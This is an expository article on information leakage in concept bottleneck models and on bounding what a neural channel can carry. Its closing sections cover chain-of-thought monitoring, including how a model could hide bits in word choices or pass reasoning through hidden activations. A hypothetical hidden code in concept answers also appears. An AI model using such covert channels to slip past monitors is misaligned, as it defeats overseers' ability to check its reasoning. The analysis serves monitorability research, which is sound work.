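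Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one to grade arthritis from x-rays of knees. A concept network g turns the x-ray x into a list ĉ of ten numbers, one for each finding that radiologists use in grading, such as bone spurs or a narrow joint space. A label network f receives only those ten numbers and predicts the grade:

ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x))

Another of their models identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as the colour of the wings. A person can inspect and correct the concepts. If g reports a bone spur where the image only has a flaw, a radiologist can change that number, and f computes a new grade. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) points out that some recent systems built on language models have the same structure. The language model answers a fixed set of questions, and a rule turns the answers into a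 decision, such as whether an agent may take its next action.

If two x-rays produce the same ten numbers, they get the same grade, whatever the weights, because the graph gives the image no other path to the grade. But g computes each number from the whole image, so it could put anything it extracts into any of them. Only training ties a number to its concept. Researchers use "leakage" for whatever the numbers hold beyond the intended concepts.

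### Three ways to train the model

Each training example consists of an input x, its true concepts c, which people have recorded, and its true label y. Let L_C be the loss for wrong concepts and L_Y the loss for a wrong label. Koh and colleagues compared three procedures:

| Training | Concept network g minimises | Label network f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y), using the true concepts |
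| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(g(x)), y), after g has finished training |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) | The same sum, at the same time |

In joint training, λ determines how much weight the concepts get. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network with no concepts, and as λ becomes very large, the procedure approaches sequential training.

The bottleneck did not make the x-ray model any less accurate. For birds it did, but joint training recovered most of the difference:

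| Training | X-rays, typical error in the grade | Birds, share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Koh and colleagues explained that joint training can refine the model's version of the concepts to improve its predictions. Joint training also allows leakage, because the label loss pushes each concept number towards whatever helps to predict the label. The concept loss does little to prevent this. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) observe that the loss rewards a number for holding everything about its concept without penalising it for holding other information. In the worst case, a number could encode the entire input and still satisfy the concept loss.

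### One number, two facts

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, demonstrate leakage with two yes-or-no concepts and a label that is true if either concept is:

y = c₁ OR c₂

They trained several models on this task and plotted the activations for concept 1. In a model that passes on only yes-or-no answers, the activations were mostly close to 0 or 1. In a jointly trained model with λ = 1, they also varied with concept 2 and the label. With λ = 0.01, they strongly predicted both concept 2 and the label, and their distribution looked more like the label's than concept 1's.

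These invented activations show how this can happen without a single wrong answer about concept 1:

| c₁ | c₂ | y | Concept 1, faithful | Concept 1, leaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Rounding at 0.5 gives the right answer for concept 1 in every row of both columns. But the leaking number is different in each row, so concept 2 can be read from it too. A label network could predict y = 1 whenever the leaking number is above 0.2, without using concept 2's own number.

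This becomes a problem when someone corrects the model. In the second row, concept 1 is absent, so a person might replace 0.40 with 0. The new value is right, but the label network now wrongly predicts y = 0, because it had used the 0.40 as information about concept 2.

### Measuring the leak

Parisini and colleagues define two scores. Both use mutual information, I(a, b), which is the number of bits by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and entropy, H(b), which is the total uncertainty about b. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the true concept does:

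CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Both scores range from 0 to 1, and a model's overall scores are averages over its concepts or pairs of concepts. Subtracting the true values matters because concepts are supposed to predict the label, and often each other. In the table, if all four rows are equally common, the label has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The true concept 1 gives 0.31 bits of information about the label, or 38% of the total, while the leaking number gives all 0.81, so its CTL is 0.62. If concept 2's own number is faithful, the ICL is 0.71. For the faithful column, both scores are 0.

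A different measure appears in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) and in the work of Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

The conditional measure is the information that the predicted concepts give about the label to someone who already knows all the true concepts. In the OR example it is zero, even for the leaking number, because the two true concepts already determine the label. CTL and ICL detect that leak, in which one number holds a fact that belongs in another. The conditional measure instead detects facts about the label that are missing from the list of concepts. Makonnen and colleagues estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together. In their simulations the estimate usually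 fell when they reduced the leak, but it was sometimes negative, even though real leakage cannot be.

Parisini and colleagues tested whether their scores matter in practice by replacing every predicted concept with its true value and comparing the model's accuracy with that of a label network trained on true concepts. A model that relies on leaked information does worse in this comparison. They trained many models on each of eight datasets: two versions of each of three synthetic datasets, the bird photographs, and images of skin lesions. The correlation between a model's CTL and its shortfall in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was statistically significant on all eight datasets. For ICL, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was significant on five. For an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.82.

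The scores are therefore useful for comparing models, but a low score does not guarantee that corrections will work. On the skin lesions, where the correlation was weakest, CTL accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how well corrections worked. Concept accuracy can be far more misleading. Two models trained on images of simple shapes, with λ at 0.1 and 0.01, both predicted concepts and labels with an accuracy of 1.000. When the true concepts replaced the predicted ones, the model with λ at 0.1 had no shortfall, but the one with λ at 0.01 fell 67 percentage points short. Its yes-or-no concept predictions were already correct, so it must have relied on their exact numerical values.

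Leakage increased under four conditions in these experiments:

- *Weak concept supervision.* Raising λ reduced leakage, but never to zero. Above about 10, training often failed to learn the label properly.
- *Numbers with too much room.* For yes-or-no concepts, unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities between 0 and 1.
- *Missing concepts.* Removing a large share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
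- *A label network that is too simple.* A linear network cannot compute whether exactly one of two concepts is true, for example, so the concept network has an incentive to work out the answer and pass it on. Leakage increased in 7 of 9 comparisons of this sort.

Missing concepts are probably the hardest to avoid. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive it looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts covers that. If the model detects signs of spread in the biopsy, training can encode them in the number for the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the information about spread that reaches the label network.

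### Leakage without joint training

Researchers first blamed joint training. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, 2021) trained models on the knee x-rays with only one of the ten concepts at a time. They compared each model with a predictor given the true value of that concept, which a faithful model should not beat by much. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, hardly worse than the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts, while the predictors had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. Models trained independently or sequentially generally had errors much closer to the predictors', and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only procedure that works as intended.

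A month later, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that sequential training can leak as well. The task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The researchers removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were always false and could not help. The concept network finished training before training on the odd-or-even task began, yet a label network given its probabilities was right 69% of the time instead of the expected 50%.

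Leakage occurs because a probability carries more information than a yes or a no. The probability that a digit is a four depends on how far the image lies from the network's boundary between fours and other digits. A one and a nine are both not fours, but they lie at different distances from that boundary, and the label network can use the difference. Leakage can therefore occur even when the label loss puts no pressure on the concept network, because the information is already in the probabilities.

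Mahinpei and colleagues got a similar result with meaningless concepts. They drew random planes through the space of possible images and defined each concept by which side of a plane an image fell on. With 100 such concepts, a label network told odd from even digits with 92.4% accuracy when given probabilities and 78.3% when given yes-or-no answers.

They took the second figure as a sign that binary concepts can also carry unintended information, and Makonnen and colleagues cite the result as a weaker form of leakage. Parisini and colleagues write that binary models, by definition, cannot leak. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as leakage. The 78.3% seems to come from the true answers, not from a network's predictions. Which side of a plane an image falls on is a fact about the image, and a hundred such facts reveal a good deal about the digit. Parisini's scores subtract whatever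 the true concepts reveal, so they would not count this information as leakage. The result is better read as a warning that a long list of concepts can describe much of the input, even if every number is faithful to its concept.

Even so, "by definition" is slightly too strong. Leakage is impossible if the binary predictions are always right, because they are then identical to the true concepts, but predictions can be wrong, and the errors can follow a pattern. Suppose the detector for fours makes only one kind of mistake, which is to take some nines for fours. In data without fours, every "yes" then means that the digit is odd, though the true concept is always "no". A label network trained on the predictions could learn to use this pattern. Parisini's binary models are also trained independently, which makes such patterns hard to exploit, because the label network learns from true concepts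 and never encounters the detector's mistakes during training. The combination works well in practice, as the scores of Parisini's binary models did not differ significantly from zero on any dataset.

### Rounding, extra paths and penalties

According to Almudévar and colleagues, Havasi and colleagues introduced binary models in 2022 as a remedy for leakage. In these models, the concept network rounds each probability to yes or no before the label network receives it, which removes the differences in distance that Mahinpei and colleagues had found. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial datasets in which the concepts reveal nothing about the label. A model that passed on probabilities was still highly accurate, but rounding reduced its accuracy to about 50%, the level of guessing.

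On those datasets, the drop in accuracy was the desired result. On a real task it is a cost, because a label network that receives only a few yes-or-no answers cannot use anything the concepts leave out. Designers have therefore added a deliberate side channel from the input to the label network:

ŷ = f(ĉ, ψ(x))

Here ψ(x) is a set of unlabelled numbers computed from the input, which are supposed to carry whatever the concepts lack so that the concept numbers don't need to. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on a task with three independent facts, in which the label is true if at least two of the facts are. Their model had labelled concepts for only two of the facts, and they measured how well those two concept numbers revealed the third, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was about 0.75 without an unlabelled number and about 0.69 with one. A model with labelled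 concepts for all three facts scored about 0.65. The unlabelled number thus removed more than half of the leakage beyond that of the three-concept model, though it did not reliably hold the missing fact.

With a side channel, the graph also no longer guarantees that two inputs with identical concepts get the same label. If their labels differ, nobody can tell why from the concepts.

Almudévar and colleagues keep the bottleneck and add a penalty for leakage to the training objective. Writing zⱼ for the number that represents concept j, they want

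I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ) = 0

This means that for someone who knows the true concept, the number reveals nothing more about the input. They cannot compute this quantity directly, so training maximises

log q(y | z) + β Σⱼ log q(cⱼ | zⱼ) − γ Σⱼ KL( p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ) )

The first term rewards correct labels, and the second rewards correct concepts. The third contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they are the same. Here it compares the distribution of zⱼ for this input with one that depends only on the true concept. The model adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each number. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty for each number is then half the squared distance between its target and the network's output before noise is added.

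If a bone spur is present and the network outputs 3.2 when the arthritis is severe and 2.8 when it is mild, the penalty is 0.2²/2 = 0.02 in both cases. Training multiplies this penalty by γ and weighs it against the benefit of a better prediction, so a small difference between the outputs may remain. The noise makes that difference hard to read, but if the software stopped adding noise, a label network could distinguish 3.2 from 2.8 every time. The penalty is also an average over the training data, and an unusual input might produce a number far from either target. Almudévar and colleagues report that their models are more interpretable than existing alternatives and respond better to corrections. But like the filters in StyleGAN3, the penalty weakens a channel that remains in the graph.

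### A clean score with an open bypass

Leakage scores measure information in the concept numbers, so they can miss information that bypasses those numbers. Skirzyński and colleagues found such a case with a synthetic benchmark in which models sort pictures of robots into two invented types. A known rule determines the type from body parts, including whether the feet are pointy or flat. One set of concepts imitates what people might list after seeing a limited sample. It includes six specific foot shapes, but the test pictures contain ten, so for 40% of the robots the concepts do not show whether the feet are pointy or flat.

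They trained four kinds of model with these concepts. The standard model has one number per concept. A concept embedding model gives each concept a list of numbers, and a probabilistic model represents it by a distribution. An energy-based model learns how well images, concepts and labels fit together. The table gives the leakage scores, which come from a single training run, and the results of two tests on the robots whose concepts the researchers changed. In one test they supplied the true concepts. In the other they gave each model back its own answers, rounded to yes or no:

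| Model | CTL | ICL | Accuracy change, own answers | Accuracy change, true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Concept embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

Until somebody corrects a concept, the energy-based model predicts the label from the image without using its concepts. Its scores on both leakage measures are almost perfect because the label does not depend on the concept numbers, so they contain little extra information. A designer has to check both the computation graph, which would have shown this bypass immediately, and the contents of the concept numbers, which the graph cannot show even in a real bottleneck.

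Giving a model its own answers, rounded to yes or no, is a simple way to find out what it relies on. Rounding changes no answer, so a faithful model should lose little. The test is imperfect because rounding also removes real uncertainty, turning a probability of 0.55 into a plain yes. Still, some losses are too large for that to be a likely explanation. When an image-recognition model, rather than people, had labelled the concepts, the energy-based model lost 44.5 percentage points when given its own answers and 43.2 when given the true ones.

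Skirzyński and colleagues saw a similar pattern in photographs of 25 species of bird. A model with concepts labelled by people was right 39.6% of the time, and 70.6% of the time after they corrected every concept. A model with automatically labelled concepts fell from 84.8% to 44.5% when they corrected all its concepts. Anyone comparing only accuracy before corrections would have picked the second model. The comparison comes from one training run, but the difference is very large.

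### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because people have to label every example and cannot know in advance which concepts a future task will need. A model that must identify reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly if its other concepts are pure. The missing information is

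I(Y; X | C)

which is what the input reveals about the label beyond the listed concepts. When this is well above zero, a model can be accurate only if some of the information gets to the label network anyway. Espinosa Zarlenga also cites user studies in which people preferred accuracy to interpretability, and concludes that designers should control leakage instead of banning it.

Leakage is benign, on this account, if each concept's representation splits into a part C̄ᵢ, which changes when someone corrects the concept, and a remainder Rᵢ, which does not. Two conditions must hold. Sufficiency means that the remainders together contain everything relevant to the label that the concepts leave out:

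I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localisation means that what a concept contributes to the label is in the part that a correction changes:

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

where the subscript −i stands for all the other concepts. In the OR example, the leaking number fails this test. The information about concept 2 is in the same number that a correction to concept 1 overwrites.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss: the error in the label after every concept has been set to its true value. If the label network is flexible enough and corrections leave the remainder alone, the lowest value this term can reach is

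H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The data fix H(Y | C), so the loss can fall further only if the remainder holds more label information, which is the sufficiency condition. Localisation has no such proof. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it follows because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the supplied concept value is easier than encoding the same fact again elsewhere.

The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model had a side channel of 500 unlabelled numbers and trained with the extra term. The other trained independently and had only the concepts:

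| | Concepts only | With side channel and extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Quality of concept predictions (AUC) | 93.9% | 93.7% |

The model with the side channel also became more accurate as a person corrected more concepts, which it did not do without the extra term. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights that this model and the concepts-only model used for each species. On average, the two models had 4.31 of the five in common, about as many as two separately trained copies of the concepts-only model (4.45). Without the extra term, they had only 2.01 in common. Other tasks showed the same trends.

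This is good evidence against the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. The robot benchmark also gives some support. With the incomplete concepts, perfect corrections to every concept raised the concept embedding model's accuracy from 85.8% to 87.6% and the standard model's from 77.6% to 85.7%. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88%. However, the leaked information was not always usable. The concept embedding model's activations contained the shape of unfamiliar feet, but in a form that its label network, trained only on familiar feet, could hardly use.

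Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models stop responding to corrections, that changes in the data can make this worse, and that leakage may help a model learn misleading shortcuts, though other networks have this problem too. Corrections that raise accuracy are also imperfect evidence that the label network uses the concept. Concept embedding models hold two lists of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects one of them. Parisini and colleagues found that in two of five datasets, the list that matched the truth held more information about the label than the other. The concept network has the whole image, so it can put better information about the label in the list that a truthful correction selects. The correction can then raise accuracy partly because that list is more informative.

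The argument about explanations is weaker. Espinosa Zarlenga writes that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. But if a model's label network receives only yes-or-no answers, those answers determine all its predictions, including the wrong ones. They do not explain the bird's actual species. In the model with the side channel, 500 unlabelled numbers probably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy, and nobody knows what they represent. Comparing the five largest weights does not show how much these numbers matter, because hundreds of smaller weights can together have more effect than five large ones.

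Whether leakage can be benign therefore depends on what the bottleneck is for. Someone who wants accurate predictions and a way to give the model hints may have good reason to accept leakage, but a lender who has promised to decide only on stated concepts does not. If illness predicts default and is not among the concepts, sufficiency requires the remainder to contain whatever the applicant's file reveals about illness that helps predict default.

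## How much can a bottleneck carry, and can the amount be bounded?

A designer who can't control what a channel's numbers mean can still try to limit how much information they carry. Making the bottleneck narrow is not enough, because a single number can hold a long message. The amount is bounded only if the running model rounds the values to a fixed set or adds noise to values of limited size. Even a strict bound can leave room for a lot of unintended information.

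### Why a narrow layer can hold a lot

A single real number can encode any finite message. For example, we can replace each letter with its two-digit place in the alphabet and write the digits after a decimal point, so the word "ill" becomes 0.091212. A longer message only needs more digits, and a real number in mathematics has infinitely many.

Computers store numbers with limited precision. A 32-bit number can take at most 2³² values (about 4.3 billion), so it carries at most 32 bits. The knee x-ray model had ten concepts, and ten 32-bit numbers could carry 320 bits, enough for 40 characters of text at eight bits each.

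This capacity matters only if a network can read the code. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* that language models can read surprisingly dense codes. They froze a model's weights, put one extra list of numbers in front of a text, and used gradient descent to adjust the list until the model predicted the text correctly. Such a list normally represents one token, but with a single list, Llama-3.1-8B predicted at least 99% of the tokens in passages of up to 1,568 tokens, given the correct text up to each point.

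Much of the text came from the model's own knowledge of English. When the passages were random words, the limit fell to 792 tokens. To separate the list's contribution from the model's, Kuratov and colleagues measured how much the list reduced the model's uncertainty about the text. For Llama-3.2-1B, the reduction was about 2,100 bits. The model's list has 2,048 numbers, which could hold 32,768 bits at 16 bits each, so the model used about 6% of that capacity.

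The search had to start again for every text. Networks trained to compress text in a single pass can usually compress it about tenfold without loss. Ordinary training therefore may not fill a channel, even though the channel's numbers can hold far more information than such networks put in them.

### Why a measurement is not a limit

Another approach is to measure how many bits a layer reveals about the network's input, their mutual information. For an ordinary network this measurement is useless. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explain that there are two cases when the network adds no randomness and uses a smooth, always increasing function such as tanh:

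- If the input varies continuously, the mutual information is infinite.
- If the input comes from a finite set, the mutual information equals the input's own entropy for almost any weights. It is therefore the same at every layer, before and after training.

One network that researchers often study has 4,096 equally likely inputs and hidden layers that narrow from 12 neurons to 2. Identifying an input takes 12 bits, and the 2-neuron layer still holds all 12 bits in tiny differences between its activations.

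Researchers had nevertheless published graphs in which the information in each layer rose and then fell during training. They estimated the information by binning, which means dividing the range of each activation into intervals and treating all values in an interval as the same. In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues objected that the network does no binning, so the result depends on the intervals the researcher picks. The fall also mostly disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU.

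The difference matters for confinement because the next layer receives the neuron's exact output rather than the interval it falls in. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.412 for healthy applicants and 0.418 for ill ones. With 30 intervals between −1 and 1, both values fall in the same interval, so the measured information about illness is zero. But a neuron in the next layer could subtract 0.415, multiply by 1,000 and apply tanh, which gives about −1 for healthy applicants and +1 for ill ones.

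Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that binning actually measures clustering, or how closely a layer groups similar inputs. This measurement helps us study what a network has learned, but it doesn't put a limit on what later layers can recover.

### What it means that language models are injective

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformers almost always have this property. Two different prompts give different activations at the last token, however slightly the prompts differ. The proof has four steps:

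1. Take two prompts and consider the distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights. If the model uses only sufficiently smooth operations, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of weights.
2. Find one set of weights that separates the prompts, for instance by making an attention head read the first token that differs. This rules out a distance that is always zero.
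3. Random starting weights then have probability zero of landing in the thin set, much as a dart has probability zero of hitting one exact point.
4. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the distribution of possible weights, but it can't squash it into the thin set. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

In tests on 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, no two prompts gave the same activations. Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from activations by working from left to right, trying different tokens at each position until the model's activations matched the observed ones. This method reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens perfectly from GPT-2 Small's activations, in 28 seconds each on average. It needs the activations at every position, and the paper leaves open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last position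 alone. But anyone who obtains a server's complete record of activations could plausibly read the user's text, so a service should protect that record as carefully as the text itself.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with finite precision. At 16 bits per number, the 2,048 activations of a small Llama model have 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible combinations. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are more possible 1,932-token prompts than combinations, so some prompts must share the same activations. Experiments are very unlikely to find these pairs by sampling ordinary text, but lower precision makes them more common. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no matching pairs with activations at full precision or 8 bits, and a small number at 4 bits. Nikolaou's team found none in models with 4-bit weights. The two results are compatible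 because coarse weights can still produce precise activations.

Injectivity also doesn't mean that the model's answer reveals the prompt. Many prompts can lead to the same written answer, because choosing a token discards most of the information in the activations. An attention mask can also still block information despite the injectivity result. In von Strauss's account of the theory, either some pair of prompts gives the same activations for all weights, or almost all weights separate every pair. Two prompts that differ only inside a span blocked by Russinovich's barrier are a pair of the first kind. The second step of the proof fails for them because the mask stops every attention head outside the span from reading the token that differs.

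Injectivity is a reason not to expect information to fade on its own as it passes through many layers. The designer should assume that any existing path can carry everything in the input until some operation in the model removes that information.

### Two ways to get a real bound

The simpler way to bound the amount is to let each number take only a few values. A number with m possible values carries at most log₂ m bits, so k yes-or-no values carry at most k bits. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) applies the same formula to whole layers, where d neurons with m values each carry at most d log₂ m bits. In networks that round their activations this way, researchers can also calculate the mutual information exactly. Unlike binning, the rounding is part of the model, so the next layer receives only the rounded values.

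The other way is to add random noise. Goldfeld and colleagues treat a noisy neuron as a Gaussian channel, a standard model of a noisy communication line. Let P be the signal's power, meaning the average of its squared value, and let N be the power of the noise. Each number then carries at most

C = ½ log₂(1 + P/N)

bits. The table gives the limit for several ratios:

| P/N | Most bits per number |
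|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 3.33 |
| 90,000 | 8.23 |

The bound holds only if the model enforces a limit on the signal's power, P. Otherwise, training can multiply the signal by 100 without changing the noise, which raises P by a factor of 10,000 and the bound from 1.66 bits to 8.23. Clipping every value to the range from −3 to 3 before adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 prevents this, because P can then never exceed 9. A penalty on large values doesn't prevent it, just as a penalty doesn't prevent concept leakage.

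The noise must also stay on after training and be unpredictable to whatever reads the channel. Software usually generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and a receiver with access to the seed could subtract the noise.

Strong noise makes a network less accurate. Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to the hidden layers of a network that reads handwritten digits. The network made 50 errors on average without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 86 with 0.2, and 2,200 with 0.5. If the neurons' outputs stay between −1 and 1, each neuron can carry at most 3.33 bits with noise of 0.1 and 1.16 bits with noise of 0.5. A layer of 1,000 such neurons can therefore still carry up to 3,330 bits at the noise level that barely affected accuracy.

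A bound at one point covers everything after it. Suppose that an output Y depends on an input X only through a bottleneck T, apart from randomness unrelated to X. The data processing inequality states that

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; T)

so no later computation, however clever, can recover information about X that T does not contain. A designer only has to limit the bottleneck and can leave the layers after it alone. But the inequality requires every path from X to Y to go through T, which is a fact about the computation graph. A side channel around the bottleneck, like those that some concept models have, makes the bound worthless. The bound also applies to a single use. If someone can run the model 100 times on the same secret, the limit is 100 times higher.

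### What fits into 112 bits

The model for identifying birds has 112 concepts. If it rounds each one to yes or no, the concepts carry at most 112 bits, whatever the model's weights. Naming one of 200 species takes only log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, so more than 104 bits are left over.

A hidden code could use this spare room without making the concepts look wrong. Suppose that the concept network deliberately gives three wrong answers for each bird, and chooses which three according to the message it has to send. There are

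112 × 111 × 110 / 6 = 227,920

ways to choose them, which is enough for 17.8 bits. The concepts would still be right 97.3% of the time. A receiver could read the message if it knew the correct answers for each species and the species differed enough from each other for it to tell which answers were wrong. No one has shown that training produces this particular code, but neither the 112-bit limit nor a high score for concept accuracy would rule it out.

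Using fewer concepts would tighten the bound, but it would also remove legitimate information, and a bound below 7.6 bits would make some species impossible to tell apart. Even at 7.6 bits, the bottleneck could carry information about something other than the species.

### How much leakage security engineers accepted

Operating-system designers also had channels that they could limit but not remove. The US Department of Defense's evaluation criteria of 1985 included guidelines for them, which Gligor summarises:

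- Eliminate channels that carry more than 0.1 bits per second wherever possible.
- Slow down any that remain to 1 bit per second or less, wherever possible.
- Be able to record the use of channels that carry more than 0.1 bits per second.
- Ignore channels slower than that.

Real channels fell on both sides of these limits. On Secure Xenix, the directory-deletion trick carried about 0.5 bits per second, and another channel, which filled a table of open files, carried about 48. One remedy was to add a delay whenever a program ran out of a shared resource. Ordinary programs rarely do, so the delay mostly slowed programs that were using the channel.

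Gligor considered the thresholds poorly justified, because the harm depends on what leaks. A satellite image of 512 × 512 points, with 8 bits per point, contains about 2 million bits. A channel carrying 10,000 bits per second would need more than three minutes to leak one image, and in an hour it would leak less than 0.2% of a collection of 10,000. Gligor thought this rate could be acceptable for such images. But a channel at 0.1 bits per second, which the guidelines allow a designer to ignore, leaks a 64-bit encryption key in less than 11 minutes. To protect a key that stays in use for eight hours, the limit would have to be about 0.002 bits per second.

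A neural network designer has to do the same calculation with bits per use and the number of uses. The 104 spare bits in the bird model could hold a 64-bit key in a single use, but not much of a photograph.

### Average leaks and rare disasters

The number of bits can also be a poor guide to how dangerous a leak is. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) shows this with two programs. The secret is a 64-bit number, and every value is equally likely. Program A prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8 and prints 1 otherwise. Program B always prints the last 9 bits.

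| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Average leak (mutual information) | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing the whole secret in one try | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |
| Leak by the one-guess measure | 61 bits | 9 bits |

Program B leaks slightly more on average. But program A reveals the entire secret for one in eight of its possible values, while program B leaves an attacker with about 36 quadrillion possibilities. The average doesn't reflect this difference because program A reveals almost nothing for the other values.

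Smith therefore proposed measuring uncertainty by an attacker's best single guess. The vulnerability V is the probability that this guess is right, and the min-entropy is −log₂ V. Before the program runs, V is 1 in 2⁶⁴, so the min-entropy is 64 bits. After program A runs, V is on average about 1 in 8, so the min-entropy is about 3 bits and the leak is about 61 bits.

The one-guess measure is also limited, because it assumes that the attacker wants the whole secret. A program that reveals only whether a loan applicant is ill leaks 1 bit by both measures, even if that is the only sensitive fact in the file.

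Limiting the number of possible outputs protects against both kinds of leak. A k-bit channel has at most 2ᵏ outputs, and it can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing correctly by at most 2ᵏ, because the attacker's best strategy is to prepare one guess for each output. Program A's output would not fit through a 9-bit channel, since it can take more than 2⁶¹ different values.

The formula for a noisy channel limits only the average information sent, so some inputs can reveal much more. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the signal's average power must not exceed 9. A network could output 0 for almost all inputs and use values as large as 300 for one input in 10,000, while keeping the average power within the limit. For those rare inputs, it could use 30 values spaced 10 apart, which the noise would almost never confuse, and so send nearly 5 bits instead of the formula's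 1.66. If these inputs are the people with the most to hide, a limit on the average doesn't protect them. Clipping every value to a fixed range avoids this problem because the limit then applies to each input.

### Written reasoning as a bottleneck

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a person or another program can read it to check what the model is doing. This text is a discrete channel, in which a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log₂ 128,000, or about 17, bits. The activations that produce the token can hold tens of thousands of bits.

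If only text passes from one stage to the next, the bound applies directly. An agent that restarts from a 500-token summary of its earlier work, with no stored activations, receives at most 8,500 bits from that work. This is still a lot by the standards of computer security. By choosing between two equally natural words at 100 places in a summary, a writer could hide 100 bits, more than enough for the 64-bit key, and the summary would read normally.

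Within a single text, however, information can also reach later positions through the keys and values that attention reads from earlier ones. The data processing inequality therefore doesn't apply to the visible tokens, and 17 bits per token is not a limit on what one reasoning step can pass to the next.

The architecture limits how far this hidden route can go. In a model with three layers, an activation that the second layer produces at one position can affect the third layer at later positions, but it can't get back to the first or second. An activation that the third layer produces can affect later positions only through the choice of a token. Every path that avoids the written tokens therefore moves up through the layers and ends at the top. A long calculation in which each step depends on the previous one must at some point go through the text.

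Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned this argument into a measurement in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations between two points that a person can read. Each operation takes at most two numbers, and operations that can run side by side count as one step, so adding eight numbers takes three steps: four sums, then two, then one. The true depth is the smallest depth of any reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. This is very hard to find, so researchers calculate an upper bound from the network as built.

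The bound was 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, and 11,662 for the 27B version. The larger model has about 27 times as many weights but only 2.6 times the depth. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer, using a slightly different set of simple operations:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

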